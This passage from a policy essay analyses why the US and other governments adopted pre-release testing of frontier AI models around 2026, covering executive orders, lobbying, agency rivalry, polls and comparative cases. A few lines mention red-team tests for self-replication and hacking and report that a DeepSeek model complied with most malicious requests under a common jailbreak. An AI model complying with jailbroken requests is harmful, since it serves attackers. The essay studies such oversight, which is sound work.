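- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), and how the company protected them;
- how the model had performed in "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

The companies were to follow NIST guidance when they tested their models. NIST had 270 days to write it, but the commerce secretary had only 90 days to impose the reporting duty. Until the guidance was ready, the order required companies to report any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself and spread.

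Since nobody had a reliable measure of dangerous ability, the order temporarily based its reporting requirement on computing power. A company had to report if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

The clause did not require companies to give the government access to their models, and it did not make release depend on test results. A separate section told the Energy Department to plan and develop the government's own tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The tools were meant to cover both what models could already do and what they would be able to do in the near future.

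Supporters of the view that plans came first can cite the Federal Register text. Among the dangers that would make a model "dual-use", it lists "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets. This fairly describes what alarmed the Treasury in April 2026, and federal lawyers had written it two and a half years earlier. The definition also applied to models whose developers had added safeguards, so the lawyers had already considered that someone might get round them.

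### What was ready before Mythos

Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but the American institute survived. The Commerce Department had set it up alongside the order, so the new administration could keep it. Axios repeats the common belief that the order established the institute, but the order's sections on testing gave the work to existing departments and did not create an institute.

By then the institute had secured the access to models that the reporting clause had not given it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let it examine their major new models before and after release. The joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 later that year showed that the agreements worked in practice, at least for a short period of access. When CAISI approached other companies, it could point to an arrangement that two of their competitors had already worked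 under.

The administration then gave CAISI a new mandate in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan was mostly about building AI faster, but it also warned that the most powerful systems might soon bring new national security risks, including cyberattacks. It told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for such risks with their developers and with other agencies that had expertise in hacking and in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It also told CAISI to look for security weaknesses in AI systems from hostile countries, and to keep building and updating its national security tests. The plan asked federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

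CAISI did at least some of this before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Axios reports that observers had expected it to shift from AI safety towards helping the industry accelerate, but it kept testing. It published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. An office that already does this work regularly can respond to a new danger much faster than one that has done little of it.

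The White House may also have had a new plan. One of the two people who told Axios about the Pentagon testing framework said that work on it began before Mythos, and both thought it was fairly far along by early May. This is the most direct evidence that officials were preparing new testing rules before the alarm, but it is weak because it comes from one unnamed person, at a time when the White House had good reason to avoid looking unprepared for Anthropic's release.

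The framework was also a different policy from the one debated in May, because it covered only AI that public bodies would use themselves. A government that tests what it buys, as any careful customer would, would not necessarily have wanted to examine models before the public could use them. At most, the framework suggests that some officials already took the security of AI models seriously and had people working on tests when the subject suddenly became urgent.

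Axios also observed that many of the ideas under discussion in May were already in Biden's order. The administration had cancelled that order, but officials and companies still knew its proposals. This largely fits Kingdon's view that proposals usually evolve by recombining familiar elements.

### Do prepared governments act faster?

If preparation determines how fast governments act, a government with an office and a draft should respond quickly to an alarming release, and one without them should respond slowly or not at all. The US responses to two releases allow a rough comparison. The White House issued an order seven and a half months after GPT-4's release, and the new institute signed its first agreements with developers more than 17 months after it. After Mythos, CAISI announced three more agreements within four weeks, and Trump signed an order in eight weeks.

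We should not attribute the whole difference to preparation, because other things had changed too. Mythos had a demonstrated ability to attack computers, while much of the worry about GPT-4 concerned what later models might do. The companies had also grown used to outside testing. Even so, if CAISI had first had to invent the tests and the agreement, it is hard to believe that it could have done in four weeks what took its predecessor many months.

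Britain's record in 2023 shows that a frightened government without an office can also find money within weeks, but needs longer to assemble people who can do the tests. Britain announced funding for its taskforce about six weeks after GPT-4 came out. The institute that grew out of the taskforce dates its evaluations of frontier models only from November 2023.

The European Union only partly fits this view. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so legislators already had a draft law when ChatGPT appeared. They added duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to evaluate those models. Yet they reached agreement only in December 2023, and the duties did not apply until August 2025. The draft let them legislate on a new subject without starting again, but the process was still slow because a binding law for 27 countries needs far more agreement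 than a voluntary arrangement with three companies.

It is harder to check whether unprepared governments do nothing, because news outlets rarely report inaction. Canada's and Britain's financial authorities discussed Mythos with their banks within days or made plans to do so, but such meetings don't require a testing office.

The Trump administration also had an office, working agreements and, from July 2025, its own instructions to test frontier models, yet it made no visible move towards wider testing for most of a year. Preparation can explain why a government acts quickly once it has decided to act, but not why the decision came in spring 2026. In Kingdon's theory, something must still open a policy window for a ready proposal, and Mythos is by far the most likely cause here.

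We can also compare the measures officials adopted with the older plans. The measures should resemble those plans if officials drew on them, and should be fitted to the danger Mythos revealed if officials learned something new from it.

The May agreements closely resemble the old plans. Like the 2024 agreements, they provide for tests before and after release, and the Commerce Department described their purpose as assessing frontier capabilities in general. Mythos had more influence on the June order, which concerns only hacking, while Order 14110 had also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The June order also replaced the old trigger, computing power, with a classified threshold for hacking ability. But CAISI's agreements had already included voluntary early access, so even the order was not wholly new. On this evidence, earlier preparation explains the agreements well but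 the order only in part.

### The objection that earlier releases created the offices

One objection is that the safety institutes may themselves be the result of striking releases. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 led governments to set them up, then the plans that were ready in 2026 would be a delayed effect of the alarm of 2023, and the first view would be right.

The history supports much of this objection. No government had a safety institute before ChatGPT was released, and two announced one within a year, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

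But the 2023 order also built on earlier work. According to its Federal Register text, this included the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. The text also cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023 but had begun because of a law Congress passed two years earlier. Biden's lawyers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the power to demand reports from companies. The order's rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies extended an order dated 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term.

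These older materials gave the government legal powers and terms for describing risk, but none provided for a government office that would examine a company's model before release. Such an office was new in 2023, and that year's model releases were probably a large part of the reason for it.

The objection also conflates two releases, both of which are needed to explain the speed of the response. GPT-4 may explain why CAISI, the American testing office, existed at all, but not why it added three companies in May 2026. The urgency that spring may have come from the release of Mythos, which cannot explain the trained staff and two working agreements CAISI already had by then.

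Birkland found something similar in aviation security. The September 11 attacks produced few new ideas about how to protect aircraft. Most of the measures proposed afterwards were already familiar to specialists, who had been thinking about the problem since earlier disasters such as the Lockerbie bombing. The attacks gave them an opportunity to combine those ideas into one package. Similarly, the alarm of 2023 led to an office, a set of tests and a form of agreement, all of which officials could still use in 2026, even though many had come to power promising to undo their predecessors' work.

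## The view that interests and politics decide what is adopted

The government's period of early access shrank from 90 days to 30 in the twelve days before President Trump signed his order on AI. Lobbying explains this much better than a change of mind about the danger or earlier preparation, neither of which can account for it.

On this view, a striking release only forces officials to make a decision. What they decide depends on what companies, agencies and politicians stand to gain or lose, and on who can reach the president. If so, a few organised groups with a lot at stake should usually get their way over a large public that cares less. Officials might also treat two similar models differently because they like one developer more than the other.

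The White House seems to have held Anthropic and OpenAI to different standards in May. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, and OpenAI's access programme was already looser than Anthropic's. If officials had cared only about capability, they should have worried at least as much about GPT-5.5, because more people could use it.

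### The draft and the signed order

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full leaked text of the draft that Trump shelved on 21 May. The draft's testing provisions differ very little from those in the signed text in the Federal Register.

| | Draft shelved on 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
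| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models count | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing or preclearance | Section 3(c) denies that the testing provisions authorise it | Same words |

Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Departments had been fighting over who would run the tests. The change to Commerce's part, though seemingly a matter of protocol, put Secretary Howard Lutnick's name into an order that gave most of the work to others.

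Section 3(c) was already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so it is unlikely to be the concession that persuaded him to sign the later order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause, and they may have. A source also credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models, but the May draft already had both features.

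The supporters of mandatory approval had been losing for some time. On 8 May, two days after Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs that need official approval, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that would not require approval. Sacks may have won the voluntary design earlier in the drafting, or defended it in late May against colleagues who wanted something stricter. The only large change visible between the two texts is the loss of 60 days.

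### The calls to Trump

Officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating the May draft. According to a Washington Post account relayed in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*, three of them briefed Sacks early in the week of the planned signing, and he told them he could live with the draft. The three were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary.

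Sacks then called Trump, on Wednesday night or Thursday morning, depending on the report. He reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air.

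Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied on X that he had influenced the decision, and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Sources told Semafor that the industry's campaign worked because it appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on Vice President JD Vance's staff. Vance himself had reportedly been alarmed a few weeks earlier by what the new models could do.

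Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, many of whom had taken a side in the argument. Trump might have refused even without the calls, in which case they mattered less than the headlines suggested. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation". Politico reported a pettier reason, that some chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

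The best evidence that lobbying mattered is that Trump later accepted a 30-day review instead of a 90-day one. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that AI companies and Sacks had called a 90-day review too burdensome. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross to revive the order, and officials continued working on it through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent met at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the new version that night because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

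Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist who used to be Vance's counsel, thinks Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order" but "lost the war". He has a point, because Sacks and his allies got a shorter review but did not stop the government from setting one up. If a 90-day voluntary review could become compulsory, so could a 30-day one. The government also kept the power to define covered models and a say in who gets them early.

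### How section 3 works

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to design the scheme. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the commerce secretary and others, including the White House chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director".

Their first task was "a classified benchmarking process", a standard set of secret hacking tests with a threshold that determines which models count as covered frontier models. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting Cairncross, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, the Pentagon. Since the order doesn't define a covered frontier model in any other way, a company can't tell from the public text whether its model is one. Officials may share their assessments with developers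 "as appropriate".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers by 1 August. The framework must let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. In return, the government must protect the company's trade secrets, guard against spies and leakers among its own staff, and accept limits on how it uses the model.

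The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which happens before public release, though WIRED and others described it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week or no time at all.

The order as signed also does not specify what to do if a test goes badly (section 3). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, the day before the cancelled ceremony, that officials had put off that question.

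Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials keep any powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually reach other companies. Trump had promised developers only that the new testing scheme itself would not become a licence.

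Finally, the framework must let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". This may be the most commercially valuable part of the order. A bank or software company left off the list may remain exposed to flaws that others have had time to repair. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who on balance favoured the order, warned that officials could use the selection "to pick winners and losers". A few weeks earlier, Wiles had rebuked Hassett, writing that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

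The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the order sets no criteria for choosing partners. It advised critical infrastructure companies to consider approaching the agencies early to secure a place. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, so there were already many places to compete for.

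### Developers

AI companies disagreed about the 90-day draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported it, while Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it. Less than three weeks earlier, Musk's xAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models.

Delay hurts any developer commercially. A company that takes part in a voluntary review releases its model later than a competitor that stays out. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that pace, a model could lose its lead while officials were still examining it. A 30-day review does much less harm than a longer one, which probably explains why so many companies could accept it.

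The leading developers' reasons for supporting a review that would apply to their own models first are less obvious. Critics say they want regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage, typically by backing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get such rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among its most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported largely exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

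The June order gives little support to the critics' argument. Participation is voluntary, no company has to pay for a licence, and a small developer with an ordinary model falls well below the threshold. Anthropic's draft bill is also aimed at large developers, so rules like these would mostly burden the large companies that critics accuse of wanting them.

A company can still gain from testing even if it does not shut out startups. The company can tell customers that the government has examined its model, has a say in who gets early access, and gets a procedure it can plan around. A&O Shearman expects that developers may find the voluntary framework hard to refuse in practice, because refusing could hurt their reputation or draw the attention of security officials. Large companies with lawyers and security staff could cope with that pressure more easily than a newcomer whose first very capable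 model falls under the framework.

If Anthropic's warnings were a strategy, it was a damaging one. The company lost government business in February, could not widen access to Mythos when it wanted to, and had to withdraw two models in June. These setbacks don't prove that the warnings were sincere, since companies often pursue self-interested plans that go wrong. But the charge of self-interest applies equally to Anthropic's opponents, since Musk and Zuckerberg were developing advanced models of their own and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

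*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, found that 43% thought the rules the AI industry proposes are mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they mainly protect the public, about 15% saw both motives equally, and a third were not sure. These results are evidence of how little the public trusts the companies, but not of whether the companies' warnings are true.

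### Agencies that want the models

In the spring of 2026, government agencies wanted both control over the testing and the models themselves. The Washington Post described heated arguments in which the Commerce Department tried to keep CAISI in the lead while the intelligence agencies tried to take over. In the end, the NSA got the power to decide which models count, and Commerce got the right to be consulted. Meanwhile, NIST took down its announcement of CAISI's three new agreements, according to CIO Dive. Nobody has said why, so it is unclear whether the removal was a defeat for Commerce.

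There is a sound technical argument for choosing the NSA, since CAISI's staff may lack access to classified information or the advanced hacking expertise found elsewhere in the government. An official with no interest in departmental rivalry might have chosen the NSA too.

The choice of the Treasury is much harder to justify in this way. The order put it in charge of the clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws, work that CISA and NIST have usually led. "Neither AI nor cybersecurity are core competencies of the Treasury Department," Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by analysts at a Washington research institute, attributes the choice partly to Bessent's activity since April and partly to concern for the financial sector. The danger from Mythos would have been the same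 whichever department had taken it up, which suggests that the Treasury got the job at least partly because Bessent had done so.

Cai and colleagues reported in May that Bessent and Cairncross were quarrelling over where each man's responsibilities ended, and that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. By mid-June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Lutnick, whom some sources had described as out of favour, recovered his standing by signing the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios.

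Agencies also wanted to use the models, and early access serves that aim as well as safety. CSIS says federal agencies "scrambled" to get Mythos after April. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

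### Rivalry with China

Everyone in the debate used China to support their position. Trump gave America's lead as his reason for postponing the order, and Sacks had made much the same argument to him.

Politico found three camps in the White House, according to Raw Story's summary, *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*. Sacks's camp wanted to leave American companies free to get ahead of China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his allies drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China, and wanted higher barriers around models like Mythos to keep China from getting them. TechCentral.ie quoted a senior official as saying this group wanted to do "everything we can to stop it ending up in China". Bessent and Wiles took a middle position, favouring minimal regulation and early government access to new models.

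The order was also useful to Bessent because he hoped to explore a similar framework with China. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that those talks had waited while the administration settled its domestic policy. The desire to negotiate with China therefore helped to push the order forward, although fear of China also helped to hold it back.

We therefore cannot use rivalry with China to predict what a government will do about testing, because it makes the outcome matter more to every side. The outcome depends on who holds office and who makes the final decision, and in May that was the side that wanted speed.

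### Voters

The public wanted a far stricter order than the one Trump signed on 2 June, which let companies decline to take part in testing. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, published on 22 May, found 79% in favour of government testing before release and 87% in favour of letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute is an advocacy group, so its poll deserves some caution, but conservative activists were asking for the same thing. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had just signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release.

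Voters had long worried about AI. In August 2025, eight months before Mythos, 68% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). A week before Anthropic's announcement, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to a Quinnipiac poll covered in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The administration did not act on these concerns before April, so public opinion alone does not explain the timing of its action.

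Politicians had more reason to listen as the midterm elections of 3 November approached. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September put these questions to 1,277 adults, with a margin of error of 3 points, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reported:

- 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.
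- 55% thought it would be good to slow down AI development, and 13% thought it would be bad.
- 73% cared more about safe and responsible development, against 23% who cared more about staying ahead of the rest of the world.

The last result is awkward for Trump and Sacks, who had cited the race with China to justify a weaker order. A vast majority also wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

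On 29 September, nine days after the Reuters/Ipsos poll closed and five weeks before the elections, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. None of the four involves government testers. The signatories thought it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", and the accord states no consequences for a company that breaks it.

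Trump called this "self-policing". It let him show voters he had acted, without imposing a rule on companies that had resisted one, which is roughly what the interests view would predict. The timing doesn't prove an electoral motive, because AI agents had also broken into other companies' systems that summer, and several AI executives were calling for more oversight.

It did not satisfy many voters. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* adds that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. About 62% thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, roughly the same share as in August 2025, although a year of alarming releases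 had changed what the government did.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote that voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI policy. They cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice.

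The detailed figures make that mandate look much less specific, because none of them concern testing models. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, while 76% would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting such projects.

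People dislike data centres for many reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% said they broadly distrusted AI and the industry. People who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

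Members of Congress may nevertheless treat the result as a demand for stronger AI laws, and several bills were already pending. But a legislator could also satisfy these voters by restricting data centres, without addressing who tests a model before release.

### Why a hostile administration moved at all

Lobbyists, rival agencies and worried voters were all in place well before April 2026, yet for more than a year the administration showed no interest in wider testing. If interests decide the outcome, it is hard to explain why the outcome changed between March and June.

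Sacks's departure from the White House in March probably made it easier to draft an order, but it can't be the main reason the order was adopted. He was its best-connected opponent, and he still had influence with the president after he left. He was able to stop the signing with a telephone call in May, and he joined the decisive meeting in June.

A better answer is that Mythos changed what companies needed to do to protect the interests they already had. Banks had always wanted to keep intruders out of their payment systems, and a model that could find flaws in bulk made that much more urgent. Anthropic in effect needed government permission to give its product to more customers, but there were no published rules for when it would get that permission. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called that kind of arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Companies that would normally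 avoid oversight had a reason to prefer a short, predictable review to decisions that officials improvised case by case.

This answer saves the view but limits it. The banks' fears and Anthropic's difficulties both came from what the new models could do, so the models' abilities helped shape the outcome as well as start the argument. Interests explain why the review lasts 30 days, why companies may refuse it and why the Treasury runs the clearinghouse. But they explain the decision to have a review only in combination with the danger that made one worth having. After the May cancellation, executives of several of the largest AI companies urged the White House not to put off an order forever because, they said, their models kept getting more powerful.

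## Whether governments would have acted without the release

We can't observe what governments would have done in 2026 without Claude Mythos Preview, but we can look for striking releases that led to no testing, and for testing rules that governments wrote without such a release. If releases change officials' minds, both should be rare. If older plans matter more, governments that already have a testing office or draft rules should act after fairly minor events. If interests decide the outcome, similar releases should lead to different measures, depending on who gains from those measures.

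| Case | Trigger | Office already in place | Measure adopted | Delay | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | None | Reporting duty; a testing institute | 7½ months after GPT-4 | Release |
| China, 2023 | ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals | Internet regulator with similar rules | Security assessment and filing before public release | 4½ months to a draft, 8½ to a rule in force | Plans |
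| European Union, 2021–25 | None at first, then ChatGPT | None, but a draft law | Developers must evaluate their most capable models | 32 months from ChatGPT until the duties applied | Plans |
| California, 2024 (SB 1047) | No single release | None | None, because the governor vetoed the bill | – | Interests |
| United States, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | US AI Safety Institute | No testing duty | – | Interests |
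| California, 2025 (SB 53) | No single release | None | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents | One year after the veto | Plans |
| United States, 2026 | Mythos | CAISI | Voluntary agreements; executive order | 4 and 8 weeks | Release for the timing, interests for the terms |
| Britain, 2026 | Mythos | UK AISI | No new duty; the institute tested the model | – | Plans |
| European Union, 2026 | Mythos | AI Office | No new duty; a request for access | – | Plans |
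| Australia, 2026 | Breach of a Medicare portal | AI Safety Institute | Proposed law on independent evaluation | About 6 weeks after the public learnt of the breach | None of the three |

The table probably overstates how often governments respond to a release, because it lists well-known cases and governments that did nothing are easy to overlook. The cases are also not independent. New York borrowed from California, for example, and three rows describe responses to the same model.

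### DeepSeek R1: alarm without testing

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI. R1 could reason through problems about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors doubted that good models needed so many chips.

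Trump called the release of R1 a "wake-up call" for American companies to compete harder. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order, arguing that it had held American companies back while Chinese companies faced no such limits.

Other officials treated R1 mainly as a threat to private data. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app within days, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who proposed mandatory model reviews in November 2026, co-sponsored a similar ban for American government devices.

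None of these measures involved testing models before release. CAISI did test R1 and two later DeepSeek models, but it published the results only on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 came out. With a common jailbreak, one of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

R1 is evidence against the simple idea that a striking release leads to testing, though weaker evidence than it first seems. It showed that a Chinese company could cheaply match what an American one had already done. That was a commercial and strategic shock, but it did not reveal a new way to attack a bank. American officials could not have forced DeepSeek to submit to testing, and people had already copied the model. A testing requirement would have slowed only DeepSeek's American competitors. Mythos, by contrast, came from an American company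 that was still holding the model back.

The interests view best explains the response to R1. Officials who already opposed regulation saw R1 as a new reason to oppose it, and officials who already distrusted Chinese apps banned DeepSeek's.

### California: one veto and one law

No single release prompted Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and California's legislature passed that August. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether the models could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut them down, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors.

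OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September gave the bill's supporters an unusually good argument while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. It was the first model the company had rated a "medium" risk for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that the rating made the bill more urgent. Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days after the release, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

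OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, and so had several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom may have sincerely believed his stated reason. But the bill failed even though a developer had warned about its own new model when the finished bill needed only Newsom's signature, so the release and the preparation together were not enough to overcome the opposition.

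In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to study what the state should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) resulted from that request and came out in June 2025. It neither supported nor opposed any bill, but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would disclose how they manage risks, and the state would protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation and collect reports of harm. The report also drew on the early history of the internet to advise legislators on how to use open policy windows.

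Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a model has them (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They must also tell the state within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

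SB 53 is good evidence that a government can act without one dominant release. Models improved steadily between the veto and the signature, but people rarely attribute the law to any one of them. Its history looks much more like John Kingdon's account, in which specialists rework a proposal until others can accept it. Wiener dropped the parts that companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed the new version.

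SB 53 is weaker than a government testing requirement because it makes companies describe their own tests and does not send a government examiner to run any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as deliberate. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed, so the law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York, and New York's governor signed that state's version in December 2025, four months before Mythos.

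Wiener took almost 20 months to get from his first bill to a signed law. Trump signed his order eight weeks after the release of Mythos, but an order does not have to pass a legislature, so the release cannot be the only reason he acted faster.

### The European Union wrote its duties in advance

ChatGPT's release was only part of the reason the EU's AI Act has rules on general-purpose models, although it usually gets the credit. National governments had been discussing how the Act should treat general-purpose AI since November 2021. They adopted a common position, with a section on the subject, on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so they can hardly have written it in response.

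ChatGPT did make the subject far more important, and the final duties are much more specific than that early text. Commercial interests also shaped those duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. They failed to remove the duties, but developers can now show that they comply by following a voluntary code.

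The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. The threshold is normally 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks developers to write a safety framework before putting a model on the market. Zhang and colleagues point out that the framework must describe several risk levels, including at least one that no existing model has reached. Developers should also estimate when their models might pass the highest level, so that authorities can prepare.

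The EU's rule is meant to apply evaluation duties to new models automatically, without a particular model first causing alarm. It is the clearest example of planning leading to such duties without a release like Mythos, though it also shows how long that can take.

### China put a gate before public release in 2023

China has had a stricter rule than any of these since 15 August 2023, and fear of what models can do played little part in its adoption. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

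The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, had already created both requirements. In 2018 it told online services with the same power over opinion to assess their security before introducing new features. In March 2022 its rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app, created the filing system. It also finished rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated images, voices and text, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

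OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build their own chatbots. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. The Chinese regulator published its draft rules on 11 April, the day Alibaba presented a competing model. The draft would have required an assessment of every generative service open to the public. After comments from companies and scholars, the final text limited the requirement to services that could affect public opinion and exempted research and internal use. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August, after receiving approval.

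Chinese officials therefore wrote this rule in the spring of 2023 because of ChatGPT, but the older rules shaped its content and let them write it quickly. The political interest behind the rule was control of information. To pass, a service must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found thirteen companies that registered or launched only after security clearance, and called this the signature of a licensing regime.

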